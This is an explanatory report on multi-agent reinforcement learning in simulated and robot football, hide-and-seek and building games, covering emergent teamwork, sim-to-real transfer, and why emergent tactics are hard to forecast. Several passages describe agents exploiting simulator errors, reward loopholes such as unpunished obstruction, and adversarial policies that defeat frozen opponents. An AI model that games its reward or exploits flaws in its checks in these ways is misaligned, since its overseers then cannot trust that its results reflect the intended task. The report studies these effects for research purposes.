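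In the next stage, the players practised four drills without teammates or opponents. They learned to follow a moving target, dribble the ball while following one, shoot at goal, and kick the ball to a distant spot. The researchers turned the best performer in each drill into a model of how to move. In the final stage, training penalised a player if its behaviour strayed too far from a mixture of the four models.

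The players met each other only in that final stage. The researchers trained three separate populations of 16 players, each for 80 billion steps, which took about six weeks. As in the 2019 study, match results determined which players others copied and how the reward weights evolved. After about two weeks, the best player could decisively beat all 13 opponents that the researchers had set aside for testing.

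Each team consisted of two copies of the same player, which made teamwork easier than it had been for the 2019 spheres, which had to play with whichever of the 32 players they drew. A player could learn to rely on a partner that would act exactly as it would in the same position. Tests against unfamiliar opponents don't show how well a player would do with an unfamiliar teammate.

The humanoid game also rewarded only the player closest to the ball on each team for running towards it. This removed most of the incentive for a second player to join the chase, which comes close to the rule "the nearer robot goes" from the loose-ball example. Liu and colleagues describe their helper rewards as not directly encouraging coordination, and none of them rewards passing or good positioning. Still, the humanoid players had a little more help from the designers than the spheres did in learning to leave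 the ball to a teammate.

### Two measures of teamwork

To measure whether the players shared the work, Liu and colleagues looked at how often both members of a team were within 2 metres of the ball. Their measure of division of labour is

1 − (share of time both players are near the ball) / (share of time at least one is)

If at least one player is near the ball 60% of the time and both are near it 9% of the time, the result is 1 − 0.09/0.60 = 0.85. A value of 0 means that whenever one player is near the ball, so is the other. The measure doesn't show whether the player away from the ball is running into a good position or lying on the ground.

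Their other main measure comes from the analysis of human football and is called off-ball scoring opportunity. It estimates how likely a player without the ball is to score from a pass, by multiplying three probabilities for each place on the pitch:

- that the ball goes there next
- that the player gets to it and controls it
- that a shot from there results in a goal

If these are 10%, 60% and 30%, the opportunity is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018. For each pass of at least 15 metres, the researchers calculated this value at the spot where a player received the ball, based on the situation when its teammate kicked it. They then averaged the values. A high average means the passers found teammates who were well placed to score.

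The calculation uses estimates of how fast players run and how often they score from a given distance, which Liu and colleagues made separately for each stage of training. The measure can therefore rise because the players have become better at shooting, even if they stand in the same places. It is best read together with the other statistics.

### From individual play to teamwork

The humanoid players first learned to move and then to play together. Within six hours, they could get up after 80% of their falls. During the first day (1.5 billion steps), they became faster and better at keeping the ball, but their division of labour got worse. Both players on a team kept running to the ball, so rewarding only the closer one for doing so was evidently not enough by itself to stop them from crowding.

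After the first day, the trend reversed, and division of labour rose to more than 0.85 by the end of training. While one player went for the ball, the other often turned and ran up the pitch before its teammate had kicked it. Off-ball scoring opportunity increased significantly. The share of passes longer than 10 metres rose from less than 20% after one day to about 40%.

About 6% of all touches ended up as passes of at least 5 metres. The percentage is low because a player who dribbles touches the ball many times before passing it. The average distance between teammates increased only slightly, and only after a week of training. As with the Chilean players, the improvement in teamwork shows more in who goes for the ball and where the passes go than in how far apart the players stand.

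The researchers also ran a new version of the passing test. The player with the ball started deep in its own half, its teammate waited on one wing near the halfway line, and two opponents stood in the centre. A trial scored 1 if the player kicked the ball forward towards its teammate's side, 0 if it kicked forward towards the other side, and 0.5 if it kicked backwards or an opponent touched the ball first.

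A player that ignored its teammate would average 0.5. Early in training, the players scored below this because they tended to kick away from their teammate. The researchers suggest that the players may have been trying to keep out of each other's way. After six weeks of training, the average was 0.6, a modest improvement. The test only measures whether the ball went to the correct side, not whether the teammate got it. The 2019 test counted completed passes, so its results aren't directly comparable with these.

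### What happened when the researchers rewarded teamwork

If the goal is teamwork, an obvious idea is to reward it. Liu and colleagues tried this with the humanoid players by adding two rewards to the standard ones. One encouraged players to kick the ball towards their teammate, and the other encouraged them to spread out so that their team controlled more of the pitch. They also tried leaving out parts of the standard training. For each version, they trained three populations of 16 players:

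| Version of the training | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard: drills and basic helper rewards | Best performance, similar in all three populations |
| Standard plus two teamwork rewards | Good, but generally worse than the standard version |
| Drills, but rewards only for goals | Very poor: players scored goals but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall |
| Basic helper rewards, but no drills | Poor: players never learned to move and handle the ball properly |

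The teamwork rewards barely changed most of the statistics, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. The players seem to have shot or kicked forward less, perhaps because they were rewarded for kicking towards a teammate even when the goal was open. Evolution could in principle have reduced the weights of the new rewards until they did no harm, but Liu and colleagues suspect that 16 players were too few to tune so many settings at once.

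The best teamwork came from players with no explicit reward for it. Rewarding teamwork might still help in some cases, since the researchers tried only two such rewards, and a larger population might have made better use of them. But to reward passing, a designer has to specify when a pass is a good idea, which players rewarded for winning can work out themselves.

The players who skipped the drills learned strange ways of playing. In two of the three populations, they rolled across the pitch and never learned to run. In the third, they ran to the ball, fell on it and moved it along with their hands. The designers had left out a handball rule to keep the game flowing. Unlike box surfing, these tricks gave the players no advantage over normally trained ones. The players discovered them easily and got stuck using them. A player could also have learned them without a teammate.

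### What the researchers hoped for and what surprised them

In 2019, Liu and colleagues studied whether competition could lead separately trained players to cooperate. Passing was an obvious form of cooperation in football, but it was unclear whether it would emerge without a shared component in training or a reward for passing. In the humanoid study, researchers then tested whether the same could happen when the players also had to learn to run and keep their balance. DeepMind presents the result as a similar effect with much harder movements.

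Neither study describes a team tactic that surprised the researchers. Nobody programmed the crosses and one-twos, but they are familiar from human football. This was cooperation that the designers wanted, in a form they could recognize. The researchers had added the two teamwork rewards to improve performance, but performance got worse.

The researchers may have found no surprising tactics partly because of what they measured. They counted passes, interceptions, possession and good positions because these matter in human football. In the humanoid game, players could collide and there were no fouls, so one player could have blocked an opponent while its teammate ran towards the goal. None of the published statistics measured this kind of blocking, so someone would have had to notice it in the recordings.

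## Do learned team tactics appear on physical robots?

Some learned team tactics do appear on physical robots, but the clearest examples in football come from teams of two. Robots running policies learned in simulation have passed to a teammate, intercepted the ball and obstructed a rival team. In 2026, humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time, but at least one of the two teams followed tactics that people had programmed.

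### One robot against one

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) taught humanoid robots about half a metre tall to play one-against-one football. They first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score against an opponent that fell over and stayed down. They then combined the two into one player, which trained against earlier versions of itself. All the training happened in simulation. The physical robots then used the finished policy, while cameras around the pitch tracked the ball and both players.

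In matches between physical robots, the player stayed between an attacker and its own goal and shielded the ball with its body. The reward had terms for scoring and conceding but none for blocking. In a simulated test where a motionless opponent had the ball, the player first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal in all ten trials. When the opponent stood elsewhere, the player went straight for the ball. In a test with physical robots, a motionless opponent stood between the player and the ball. The player walked around the opponent in all ten trials and scored in nine.

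The player also learned to turn by pivoting on the corner of one foot, which the researchers list among its surprising strategies. Physical robots turned four times as fast this way as with a conventional scripted routine. The movement doesn't depend on a simulator error, because a real foot can pivot too.

In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) removed the cameras around the pitch, leaving the player with only its head camera and internal sensors. It learned to look around for the ball without a reward for finding it. The paper's examples of searching and blocking come from simulation, but physical robots did follow a moving ball with their heads and walk up to it to shoot.

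None of these players had a teammate. In a preliminary two-against-two experiment, Haarnoja and colleagues saw players leave the ball to a teammate that was closer, but the players also became less agile.

### Two four-legged robots against one

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) put a learned team on a physical pitch in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*. Their four-legged robots find the ball with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The robots broadcast their positions to each other, but each makes its own decisions.

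The researchers first trained separate policies for walking, dribbling and kicking. They then trained a team policy that chooses one of these skills and one of eight directions five times a second, which is much easier to learn than controlling every joint directly. Against a static opponent in simulation, the two-level system won 98.3% of games, compared with 37.5% for a single policy that controlled the joints.

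Attackers and defenders took turns to learn. The attackers began against a robot that moved at random and one that always walked towards the ball. After each evaluation, the researchers calculated a score:

s = share of games won + 0.5 × share of games drawn

In the one-against-one version, a side had to reach a score of 0.8, for example by winning 70% of its games and drawing 20%. A copy of its policy then joined the pool of opponents, and the other side started training. In each training game, the side in training faced an opponent picked at random from the whole pool.

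Scoring a goal earned 1,000 points and conceding one lost 1,000. Passing earned no reward. Approaching the ball earned a small reward, but only for the nearest teammate, as in the simulated humanoid game.

The researchers had also trained a skill for stopping an incoming ball. The team policy used it occasionally at first and then abandoned it, because the robot lost time turning towards its teammate and back towards the goal. Dribbling or kicking the moving ball was faster.

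The published examples from simulation and from physical robots differ considerably:

| Behaviour | In simulation | On physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | Attackers pass or run alone, depending on the defender | A pass and goal against a scripted ball-chaser, and a pass to a human teammate that led to a goal |
| Interception | A defender breaks up a pass and scores, while another stops two shots | A learned defender intercepts the ball and counterattacks against a robot and a human |
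| Luring | One attacker waits for the defender to approach, then passes | No example |
| Switching roles | One attacker blocks the defender's path, then receives a pass and shoots | The defender turns to attack after its interception |

The physical pass shows that the robots could carry out the tactic, but it was an easy test of their decision-making because a defender that always walks towards the ball leaves the other attacker free. Su and colleagues give no success rates for the physical matches, so we can't tell how often the pass worked.

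In simulated games against the same kind of defender, the attackers won 89.2% of 1,000 games when everyone started in the usual area. This fell to 81.9% when the defender could start in a larger area, and to 68.9% when the attackers could. The tactic was therefore sensitive to starting positions even in simulation, where the robots didn't have to deal with real ground or a real ball.

### Pairs on an almost empty pitch

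In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of robots in a deliberately crude simulator, which represented each robot as a rectangle that had no legs or momentum and moved exactly as commanded. The physical robots were NAOs, small humanoids that RoboCup teams had used for years, and they relied on existing software for walking, kicking and finding the ball.

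Both robots received the same reward and played without a learning opponent, either on an empty pitch or against a robot that stood still. The researchers chose three starting positions from which cooperation would help. Across these positions, the physical pairs scored in 27 of 30 trials on the empty pitch and in 23 of 30 against the stationary robot.

In a detailed simulator, robots running the learned policy scored about as often as robots running hand-written code by B-Human, a leading RoboCup team, but took longer to score from every starting position. The trials show that a learned policy for two robots can work on hardware, but because they measured goals rather than passes, they are weaker evidence of how much each robot responded to the other.

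Some changes to the simulator made it less realistic. The researchers quadrupled the size of the robots, halved the goal and removed the delay before a kick. With realistic dynamics, the simulated robots tended to learn good individual play and never progressed to cooperation. The enlarged robots may also have learned to keep their distance because of their size.

### Robots that obstruct and steal

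Another physical test used a building contest instead of football. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built small wheeled robots that can carry blocks and fold out ramps. Two teams each tried to build a two-storey structure, but there was one block too few for both to finish. As in the football study, one team stopped learning while the other learned to beat it.

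One robot learned to enter the other team's area and raise a block there to prevent that team from finishing. The researchers saw this tactic in both of their simulators and on physical robots. The researchers also show a robot taking a block from the opponents' structure and using it to complete its own team's structure.

Both tactics made sense because the rules allowed only one team to win. Like the hiders who walled in the seekers, the robots learned to interfere with their opponents as well as do their own work. But a single robot can obstruct or steal without help, so although these tactics benefit the team, they aren't strong evidence that teammates coordinated.

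### Larger teams in simulation

Researchers have trained larger football teams, but mainly in simulation. *MARLadona* (Li, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) trained teams of up to three players and then let the same policy play with up to eleven on each side. The players are cylinders with a kick command and no legs. They won 66.8% of three-against-three games against HELIOS, a hand-written program that has won six world championships in RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation league. HELIOS had to play in an unfamiliar simulator, although the researchers copied its movement and kicking rules as well as they could.

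The players needed helper rewards to find the ball at all, but these rewards later made them play worse. The researchers removed the rewards once the team was winning 75% of its games. A team that kept them won only 12 of 100 games against the standard team and drew 5. The policy could still pass in eleven-against-eleven games, but players often bunched together and sometimes brought the game to a halt.

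Taourirte and Mia (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments*, also tested learned four-against-four play only in simulation.

Larger physical teams have used learning for part of their play. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that won 7 of its 8 matches and the second-tier division of a 2024 RoboCup league, with five robots on each side. Each robot had four learned behaviours, for midfield play, contests for the ball, play near the goal and positioning. Hand-written rules chose between these behaviours and set where each supporting player should move, so people had largely decided in advance how the robots would share the work.

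### Eleven against eleven at RoboCup 2026

RoboCup is an annual robotics competition. The 2026 event ended on 5 July in Incheon, South Korea (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*). It included the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids, B-Human from Bremen and HTWK Robots from Leipzig (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*).

The match was a demonstration outside the regular tournament. In the tournament, B-Human won every match in its division, with three or five robots on each side, and beat HTWK 6–0 in the final.

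B-Human's robots learned to walk, kick and get up through reinforcement learning, and they use a trained neural network to detect the ball and other robots. People programmed the teamwork, which Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026), in *B-Human '26*, describe in detail. It works roughly as follows:

- The robots vote on a formation from a prepared list, mainly according to where the ball has been and how many players are available.
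- Each robot calculates which player should take which position, so that the longest walk is as short as possible.
- Each player looks for the best spot within its own zone, using a formula that depends on its role.
- The player with the ball estimates, for each teammate, the chance that a pass succeeds and the chance of scoring afterwards. It passes if the product of the two beats its own chance of scoring.

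With ten outfield players, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign the positions. Trying them all took 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, but the robots update their decisions 60 times a second. A faster algorithm took less than 1 millisecond.

The software also contains a hand-written solution to the loose-ball problem. The robot that expects to reach the ball first goes for it, and the one already playing the ball gets a bonus so that the role doesn't keep switching. The robots can have different information, so they sometimes disagree about who is first. B-Human tuned the system so that when this happens, two robots chase the ball rather than none. Both mistakes earn 0 in the simple loose-ball game, but in a match, leaving the ball unattended is usually worse than sending two robots.

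The eleven-robot match therefore shows that a full team of physical humanoids can carry out programmed teamwork, but it isn't evidence that such teamwork can emerge from self-play.

### Why a tactic can fail outside the simulator

Training favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, even if the reward comes from an error in the simulation. Suppose a robot can either kick the ball into the goal or push it there with its body. In the simulator, kicking works 60% of the time and pushing 90%. On the pitch, kicking works 50% of the time and pushing 10%. Training selects pushing because it uses only the simulator results.

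Something similar happened to Labiosa and Hanna. In their first simulator, a pushed ball always moved at a predictable speed and direction, and the robots learned to push it instead of kicking. Real pushes were far more erratic, and physical pairs with this policy scored in only 13 of 30 trials on the empty pitch and 4 of 30 with the defender. Adding random variation to the simulated pushes made pushing less attractive, and the robots learned to kick.

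But behaviour that looks like a bug can also work on physical robots. Labiosa and colleagues used a more detailed simulator to train behaviour near the goal, and the simulated robots learned to bump the ball in with small sideways steps. This worked so well on the physical robots that the team used it in a larger area during the competition.

A higher score in simulation doesn't guarantee a higher score on the pitch:

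| Scoring test | In simulation | On physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues: get up and score, with positions from external cameras | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Tirumala and colleagues: get up and score, using the robot's own camera | 86% of 250 | 40% of 20 |
| Labiosa and colleagues: beat a goalkeeper and defender after training in a crude simulator | 62 of 100 | 4 of 10 |
| Labiosa and colleagues: the same test after training in a detailed simulator | 60 of 100 | 9 of 10 |

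The first difference could be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The drop for the camera-based player is less likely to be chance. Tirumala and colleagues point to changes in lighting and motion blur, as well as noisy sensors and the state of the battery and hardware. The last two rows rest on only ten physical trials each, but they suggest a detailed simulator helps when success depends on exactly how a robot touches the ball.

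Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that robots learned to navigate better with simple movement models based on real data than with detailed physics simulators. The detailed simulators ran too slowly for enough training, and the policies also adapted to errors in the simulated physics.

A common remedy is to vary the simulation at random, so that a tactic has to work under many conditions. Haarnoja and colleagues varied the friction, the robot's weight and the delay in its sensors, and pushed it at random. Without this variation, the physical robots fell over every step or two.

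However, random variation removes an exploit only if it changes what the exploit depends on. Varying friction in hide-and-seek would not have removed the flaw behind box surfing, so the tactic could have survived that training and still failed on a real robot.

Teams also have a problem with timing. In Zhao and colleagues' training simulator, all robots finish each action at the same moment. A physical robot that is already rolling covers the next stretch faster than one starting from rest, and turning takes longer still. One robot may therefore arrive before its teammate has moved a block out of the way, leaving the team in a situation that did not occur in training.

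Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in a second simulator with realistic timing. When robots cooperated to build a set of characters, their success rate fell from 97% in the training simulator to 47% in the second one. More training that started from situations collected in the second simulator raised the rate to 67%, and adding random failures of the robots' actions raised it to 77%. All of these figures come from simulators, although the researchers call the comparison "Sim2Real". They report no success rates for the physical robots.

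The tactics that have transferred best to physical robots depend mainly on where the robots are. Standing between the ball and the goal helps even if a robot is a few centimetres off, but a small error in a kick can send the ball wide. When Li and colleagues moved their policy to a simulator for NAO robots, the players likewise positioned themselves much as before, but their kicks transferred poorly.

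### Flaws that physical robots could exploit

A physical robot can't exploit errors in simulated physics, but it can exploit peculiarities of its real surroundings. In one-against-one games, the attackers trained by Su and colleagues learned to bounce the ball off a wall and into the goal, and this also worked on physical robots. The tactic is legitimate if the walls are part of the game, but it would be useless on an open pitch.

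None of these studies reports a learned team exploiting a flaw in the sensors, refereeing or rules of a physical match. It is only an inference that this could happen, but the robots have obvious weaknesses that a team could exploit. B-Human's robots track only opponents they have seen recently and don't share those sightings with teammates, so an opponent could benefit from approaching outside their field of view. Some of Labiosa and Hanna's trials failed because a robot didn't detect the defender standing in front of it.

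A team could learn to use such a weakness only if the weakness appeared during training. Hiding from a simulated opponent is useless if the opponent always receives everyone's position, but it could help if the opponent has only a simulated camera, as in Tirumala and colleagues' game. Training on physical robots would expose a team to real blind spots, including ones the designers didn't know about.

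At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, referees could caution or send off a robot for deliberately ramming an opponent or covering its camera, according to 韦 (2026), in *机器人运动会探营｜世界杯后，轮到机器人在绿茵场上“较劲”了*. Officials could also inspect a robot's logs for hidden human control. The bans on ramming and covering cameras show that the organizers thought it necessary to forbid these tactics, but not that any robot had learned them.

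Rules can also leave gaps. In Su and colleagues' simulation, one attacker kept the defender away from the ball by blocking its path. The reward penalized robots for getting too close to each other but did not otherwise penalize obstruction. In human football, a referee may call a foul for impeding an opponent away from the ball. If a team's reward depended on the referee's decisions, the team would earn as much from a foul the referee missed as from fair play, even if the simulation's physics were better.

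## Could the unexpected tactics have been forecast?

The designers could have forecast some of the unexpected tactics in outline, but hardly any in detail. Forecasters are best at predicting whether teammates will coordinate, provided the task rewards it, and much worse at predicting what form the coordination will take, when it will appear, and whether anything else will follow. Even researchers who wrote the rules of the game have got these wrong.

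### Will teammates coordinate at all?

Coordination is fairly safe to predict when a team shares a reward and two agents can do a job better than one. Simulated footballers, for example, learned to pass under two different training methods. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues found that two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and three locked 36% more. This is consistent with a division of labour but doesn't prove one.

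Predicting coordination is riskier when one agent can complete the task alone. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif and Atif (2026) studied two predators chasing two prey on a grid, where a single predator can make a capture. Before measuring coordination between the trained predators, they wrote down twelve predictions and the rules for scoring them. Their main prediction was that the predators would coordinate little, regardless of the learning method.

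A pair counted as coordinated only if it captured more than its members did with random partners, and if it flanked prey or caught it together more often than predators moving at random. On a 5-by-5 grid, only 2 of 24 combinations of learning methods and physical conditions met both criteria. This refuted the main prediction, but only narrowly, since neither combination met them when the predators always took their best move instead of moving at random 10% of the time.

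The researchers report the outcomes of eleven predictions, leaving out one about a larger grid at an earlier training budget. Three succeeded, one partly succeeded, two lacked support, and the results contradicted five. Two of the three successes were predictions only that one factor would affect another, not in which direction. Predicting the direction was harder. For example, the researchers expected more coordination when the prey were faster than the predators, as an earlier study of collaborative hunting had found, but the predators caught prey together least often in that condition.

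### What form will it take?

Forecasting failed in this way in the food game, where the hiders walled in the seekers instead of the food. Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance and then closed the trap with a box, without blocking its teammates' way out.

Once the researchers knew that hiders could trap the seekers, the tactic was fairly predictable. They tried three versions of a penalty for hiders who stood near the outer wall, and the hiders trapped the seekers under all three. The details changed a little. Without the penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap, and with the penalty in force all the time, the hiders used a long box to push the seekers from a distance. The amount of training needed changed much more, from 35 billion samples without the penalty to 140 billion with the strictest version.

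Sometimes the form coordination takes is unpredictable because the rules don't determine it. In the lever game described earlier, we can safely forecast that partners trained together by self-play will agree on one of the nine 1-point levers and avoid the tenth, worth 0.9 points. But a forecaster has only a one in nine chance of naming the lever they will settle on, the same chance that a partner from another training run has of choosing it.

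Studying the rules more closely doesn't help, because the same rules apply to all nine levers. The forecaster would have to know the seed or watch the run.

Hu and colleagues made the outcome predictable by changing the training. In their method, called other-play, each agent practises with a partner for whom the researchers have shuffled the labels of the nine equal levers. Suppose both choose the 0.9 lever with probability x and otherwise choose a 1-point lever. Because of the shuffling, two players who both choose a 1-point lever match only one time in nine. Their average score is therefore

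0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9

This is 0.11 when x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when x = 1. Agents trained by other-play did choose the 0.9 lever, and they also scored 0.9 with partners from other runs.

Hu and colleagues then tested agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, so they rely on hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their usual partner but only 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while the other read the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. With other-play, the average score with separately trained partners rose to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also had to learn to predict whether their own cards were playable.

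We can also use these scores to judge how well one run predicts another. Agents from separate runs that play well together have probably arrived at compatible conventions. If they play badly together, a forecaster who understands one team perfectly may still misread another team trained in the same way.

The problem also occurs in much smaller games. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs of a tiny version of Hanabi that allowed two conventions. Both conventions emerged, and players with different conventions failed to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives language models a similar task, with two equally good conventions and a safe option for players who can't tell which one their partner uses.

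Other-play works only if the designer knows which labels are interchangeable. Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that agents coordinated much better with strangers in a simple matrix game when the training population was larger. This prepares an agent better for an unknown convention, but it doesn't let us predict which convention a new partner will use.

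### The long wait for box surfing

Hide-and-seek shows how hard it is to forecast when the next tactic will appear. The hiders learned to lock away the ramps after about 110 million episodes, and the seekers began surfing on boxes after about 380 million. Nothing qualitatively new appeared in the 270 million episodes between, which made up 71% of the training before box surfing began.

An observer who stopped at 200 million episodes would have seen no new stage for 90 million episodes. The longest previous wait had been 75 million, and the latest counter-tactic had taken only 10 million, so the observer could reasonably have concluded that no more stages would appear. Even an observer who waited twice as long as the longest previous gap would have stopped at 260 million.

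Baker and colleagues also report that their standard settings took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the ramp defence. By that count, the quiet stretch lasted about 250 million episodes, which would take more than two and a half days at the same speed. Either way, an observer would have had to wait much longer than they would have expected from the earlier stages.

The researchers tracked how far the players moved boxes and ramps, but these statistics gave only a weak sign of surfing even after it began. Average box movement in the main part of the game rose slightly, so a forecaster waiting for a sharp change could have missed the tactic.

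After wrongly expecting the ramp defence to be the last stage, the researchers predicted that the game probably had no strategies beyond the six they had seen. They may be right, because in the final defence the hiders lock the boxes as well as the ramps. But the hiders' reward was still falling after they discovered that defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Given what happened after stage 4, fewer than 270 million episodes without a new strategy after stage 6 would only weakly support the new forecast.

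Extrapolating from one version of a game to another can also go wrong. In another variant, food reappeared at random places within a central square, so the hiders needed a fort that covered the whole square. When the square's sides were one sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion samples. When the ratio was one fifth, they needed 45 billion. If that trend had continued, they would have needed about 170 billion at a ratio of one quarter. Instead, they learned to build a small fort for themselves and ignore the food.

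### What changed the number of stages

Baker and colleagues repeated the hide-and-seek experiment with fewer players or less variation in the arena. They always used the same batch size, which is the amount of experience used in each update of the network.

| Players per side | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | 6 |
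| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varying shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varying shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes and starting positions | None | 2 |

All six stages also appeared with one player on each side, so they didn't require teammates. The walls mattered more, since removing them cut the number of stages to four with teams of up to three players and to two with single players.

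Without walls, the larger teams got two stages further than single players. A forecaster who reduced the team size but kept the walls would have concluded that team size made no difference. It may matter more without walls because a wall already supplies part of a fort. Without one, the hiders have more to build, and a lone hider may not enclose itself in time.

The small versions could also mislead a forecaster about which tactics to expect. In two of the versions that reached only two stages, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields. The hiders in the full game built forts, but someone who had seen only those smaller runs might have predicted better shields.

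Batch size also affected whether the tactics emerged. The standard batch held 64,000 pieces of experience, each ten steps long. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more episodes to reach the ramp defence, but with 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. A forecaster who had tried only the two smallest batches would have had no reason to expect ramp use or surfing. The slight slowdown at 32,000 was also no sign that training would fail at 16,000.

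Another experiment changed the information available during training. Each player had a second network that estimated its future reward and helped its policy learn. Normally this network received the complete state of the arena, including objects the player couldn't see. When the researchers restricted it to the player's own view, players given the same computing budget never got past stage 3, in which seekers use ramps. The rules and the players' senses were the same in both cases, so a forecast based only on these would have missed the difference.

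### What a small grid predicted about a larger one

Forecasters often have to rely on small tests because full training takes a lot of computing power. Atif and Atif checked how well such tests work by repeating their predator-prey experiment on an 8 by 8 grid. They used tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each situation and needs no neural network.

One study compared predators that learned separately with predators that shared a table of values for their joint actions. Each predator had five possible moves, so a pair had 25 combinations. In one version of the shared table, both predators carried out the combination with the highest value. In another, each predator chose its own move by averaging over what its partner might do. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, predators in the first version made two captures in 23.7 steps, 42% fewer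 than the 40.8 steps needed in the second. On the larger grid, predators in the first version were 6–15% slower in every setting.

The larger grid has two and a half times as many squares but far more situations. After subtracting the obstacles, the four animals can each occupy 23 squares on the small grid and 58 on the larger one:

- 23⁴ = about 280,000 situations
- 58⁴ = about 11.3 million situations

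Both groups trained for 200,000 episodes. On the small grid, the agents saw nearly every situation many times, but on the larger grid they saw only about half, and many of those only once. In 80–94% of the situations they encountered there, the joint-action predators had never tried the combination of moves their table rated highest. Untried combinations rated highly only because all values started at zero and most rewards were negative.

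Because of this, a minor programming choice changed which teams finished faster. When several moves had the same value, the usual code for separate learners picked the first one on the list, which was a move to the right, while the code for joint learners picked at random. With this code, teams of separate learners finished faster in five of six settings on the larger grid, but when both methods chose at random, teams of joint learners finished faster in five of six. The agents had passed a basic check by beating random players in every setting.

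Atif and Atif recommend testing agents against random opponents, measuring how much of the game they have explored, and using the same rule for ties. A small test that passes these checks is better evidence, but its results still may not hold at a larger scale. The researchers did not increase the training budget along with the grid, so too little experience, rather than size, could explain the failure on the larger grid. Exact ties are also rare with neural networks.

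For hide-and-seek, the equivalent checks would test whether the small arena contains everything a tactic might need, such as walls, and whether the players have explored enough of it. Versions without walls fail the first check, and runs with small batches fail the second because their teams never learn to build forts, so those runs provide no evidence about what happens to forts later.

### Results that run in a circle

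It can be hard to forecast even which of several finished teams will win. Liu and colleagues played a million matches between ten football teams from different training methods. They found three teams whose results ran in a circle:

- A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B
- B won or drew 71.1% of its games against C
- C won or drew 65.3% of its games against A

These figures include draws, so they don't quite prove a circle. A won more games than B only if fewer than 19.4% of their matches were draws. But Liu and colleagues also compared average goal difference, and they describe the results as non-transitive.

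The Elo ratings, by contrast, put B first with 1084 points, while C had 1069 and A was only fifth with 1016. Liu and colleagues calculate that these ratings give B a 62% chance of beating A, although the standard formula gives about 60%. Both figures wrongly make B the favourite. A single rating summarises a team's results against all opponents, so it can't show that A is good against B in particular.

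Ratings also depend on who takes part. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament where one player always chooses rock, one always chooses paper, and three always choose scissors, rock wins three games and loses one, while paper wins one and loses three. Rock looks much stronger than paper only because three of the five players chose scissors.

Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to avoid this. The method is based on a game in which two people each choose a team, or a random mixture of teams, to play against the other's choice. The researchers calculate a mixture that no opponent can exploit and use its proportions as weights for judging new teams. Adding copies of scissors doesn't change the total weight given to scissors. In the football tournament, only A, B and C received any weight, even though A would have looked mediocre in the ratings.

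Elo ratings also determined which footballers copied which during training, so a player with A's profile could disappear from a population even though it beat the top-rated player. The tactics that survive may therefore depend on which other players are in the population, which is hard to know before training starts.

### Searching for an opponent that wins

Researchers can train an opponent to find a team's weaknesses instead of predicting them. They freeze a trained agent, called the victim, and reward a new agent for beating it. The new agent's problem is much simpler than in ordinary self-play because the victim no longer changes.

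*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this with simulated humanoids that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while the new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The new blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

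The blocker won by influencing what the runner saw. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, normal starting position. The "blind" runner won 99% of its games against the fallen blocker, although it did worse than before against an ordinary blocker. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to win.

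After further training, the runner beat the fallen blocker about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained another blocker, which lay on the ground and tripped the runner, winning at least as often as the first had. They found a specific weakness each time, but fixing the first hadn't shown them what the second would be.

A search like this can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. An agent's exploitability is how much more often the best possible opponent would win against it than if both sides played perfectly. If perfect play would give each side 50% and a trained opponent wins 86%, the exploitability is at least 36 percentage points, since the search may have missed an even better opponent. This limit made Atif and Atif's test on their larger grid inconclusive, because new prey were still improving against frozen predators when training ended.

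### Repeated attacks on Go programs

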